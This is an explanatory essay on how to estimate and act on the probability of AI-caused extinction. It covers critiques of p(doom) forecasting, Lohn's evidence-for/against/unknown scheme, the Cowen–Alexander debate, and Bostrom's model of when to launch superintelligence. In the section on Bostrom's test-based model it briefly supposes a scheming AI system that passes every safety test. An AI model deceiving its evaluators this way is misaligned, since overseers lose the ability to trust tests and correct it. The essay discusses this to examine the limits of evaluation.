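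Carlsmith's six steps don't solve this problem, because somebody still has to choose each probability, but they let readers see which assumptions produce the overall probability. That is part of the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants reasoned that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes forecasters' guesses better than anyone else's.

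Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent record, so a good record on other questions may not be a reason to trust their judgment about such risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

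Those numbers are so large because very few of the questions concern rare events. Suppose the same two people forecast 1,000 independent events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The second forecaster, who gives each event a 1% chance, would expect about ten to happen, but probably none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.004%. Researchers could therefore detect the habit with a suitable set of questions. That wouldn't show who is right about AI, though, because skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over.

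Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high, which would require considering errors in both directions.

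They advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to avoid restricting AI development because, they say, restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if estimates of existential risk are so unreliable, and added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Both points are fair, because the claim about restrictions is itself a forecast about catastrophe.

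Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Scientists can calculate the danger from an asteroid if people do nothing, but AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. An estimate for each policy, like Greenblatt's separate figures for different levels of political will, is more useful to governments than a single p(doom).

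### Reporting what nobody knows

Even an agreed number can mislead people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider 15% about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

Lohn would have experts report three numbers that add up to 1:

- ***C*** is the strength of the evidence that catastrophe will happen.
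- ***N*** is the strength of the evidence that it won't.
- ***I*** is what remains unknown.

For the die with one star and two blanks showing, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calls *C* the "belief" in a star, and it is 1/6 because only one face is known to have one. "Plausibility" is everything the evidence hasn't ruled out, or 1 − *N*, which is 4/6. To get a probability, he ignores the hidden faces:

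probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

For the die, this gives 1/3. The table applies the same formula to two experts who would both report a p(doom) of 25%.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

New evidence would change the two estimates by very different amounts. Moving 0.001 from "unknown" to "evidence for" would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 40%. Moving 0.001 from "against" to "for" would raise the first expert's probability only to 25.1%.

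Lohn shows that two people can even have the same belief in catastrophe and report probabilities 250 times apart. Someone who assigns 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 to no catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance would report 0.1%. Someone who assigns 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 would report 25%. They agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. This probably doesn't describe the real groups in the 2023 project, since the worried participants found the arguments for danger more convincing. But asking separately about evidence for, evidence against and ignorance would help locate such a disagreement.

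The method has its own problems. Experts would have to invent three numbers instead of one, which they have less practice doing. Combining their answers is also difficult. Suppose one expert has 15% belief in catastrophe and another has 20%, based on independent evidence. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined belief is 32%. If both treat the rest as evidence against catastrophe, one standard method gives 4.2%. Another gives 3% but treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, so the plausibility of catastrophe is still 32%. Lohn acknowledges that choosing among such methods can lead to strange results.

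Even converting the three numbers into a probability requires a choice about the unknown part. Lohn's formula leaves it out. If the second expert instead applied the principle of indifference again and split it evenly between catastrophe and safety, the probability would be almost 50%. The three numbers don't determine whether to use that principle.

They do help people decide what to do next. The first expert might as well act on the 25%, because further research won't change it. The second has much more reason to fund research and to avoid irreversible steps while it continues. Lohn adds that reporting so much ignorance could lead to stronger safety policies, because it makes catastrophe look very plausible.

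### Does ignorance favor going ahead?

The economist Tyler Cowen draws a different conclusion from ignorance in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody in the early days of printing foresaw what it would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific future, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that people can talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt.

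The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but he argues that this uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work. Cowen might mean that inventions have rarely threatened humanity. But more intelligent species have often replaced their predecessors, so Cowen would have to explain why inventions are the better comparison. He might mean that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred. If aliens arrived, they might want to trade, study us or convert us to their religion, but listing more possibilities doesn't make an attack less likely. Or he might mean that a danger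 without proof has zero probability. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the Covid pandemic, when they treated a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as reassuring.

Alexander gives extinction from AI a 33% chance, and says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it 50%. But that 50% comes from applying the principle of indifference to two options, so pure ignorance doesn't justify 50% for catastrophe any more than it justifies 1%. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* drew the safer conclusion that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

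Alexander does not quote the most practical part of Cowen's case. Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that people have to choose between uncertain futures, and that AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other dangers. He also supports alignment research and has funded some.

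This is a better argument than the fallacy, but radical uncertainty about both futures gives no reason to prefer the one with faster AI. Cowen prefers faster AI because he expects, among other things, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that countries won't cooperate to slow it down. He may be right, but these are forecasts about the effects of a radical new technology, which he says nobody can make well.

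### When a high risk can be worth taking

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also denies that halting AI development is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and successful superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability *x* of disaster raises average life expectancy if:

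(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much people stand to gain. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom tries risks from 1% to 99% here rather than estimating the actual risk, so his result is compatible with optimism or pessimism about AI. Average life expectancy can also obscure the chance of dying immediately. At a 95% risk, life expectancy rises to 70 years, but there is only a one in 20 chance that anyone survives the launch. Bostrom notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

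Those models also allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, so the chance of surviving the launch rises from 50% to 55%. That gain easily outweighs the chance of dying during the year, which is roughly 2.5% for someone with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year raises the chance of surviving the launch only from 80% to 82%, which just offsets the chance of dying in the meantime. On these numbers, people should wait about nine years and then launch.

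Faster safety progress shortens the best delay because the risk soon becomes low, but very slow progress can also shorten it because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after researchers have a system capable of general intelligence and can study it directly. He therefore often favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

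One of his models makes the decision depend on tests. It starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one time in five. Ignoring any safety work done in the meantime, one pass would lower the average risk to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. In this model, evidence can settle much of the question even for someone who starts with no idea of the risk. But the tests are informative only because dangerous systems fail them more often. If a scheming system could pass every test, a pass would be much less reassuring.

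The largest assumption in Bostrom's analysis is that only the interests of people alive today count. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save an expected 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so the two numbers are fairly close. Someone who also counted 100 billion future people would add 10 billion expected lives to the case for waiting, so two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to delay.

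A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of living forever. Replying to another commenter, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this narrow view overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately.

Yudkowsky answered Bostrom with "Asteroid of Immortality", a parable posted on X. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, it replaces the surgery with an asteroid heading for Earth and treats the hope of eternal life as cult reasoning. The change matters because patients accept risky operations that have saved other people, but nobody has reason to expect an asteroid to cure death.

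Bostrom's formula can take account of this objection. At a 99% risk, an immediate launch would leave people with an average of 14 years, fewer than the 40 they already have. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore reject an immediate launch even if they care only about the life expectancy of people alive today. At 95%, the formula favors launching, and it is hard to imagine what present evidence could distinguish between the two risks. That difficulty doesn't matter for anyone whose estimate is between 1% and 50%, because the simple model favors launching throughout that range. The disagreement would then be about whether the model counts the right things.

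In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues against Bostrom that most people would never accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint in the forum comments that people can study the tradeoffs without deciding who should make the choice, just as a patient can read about an operation before agreeing to it. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, though, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.
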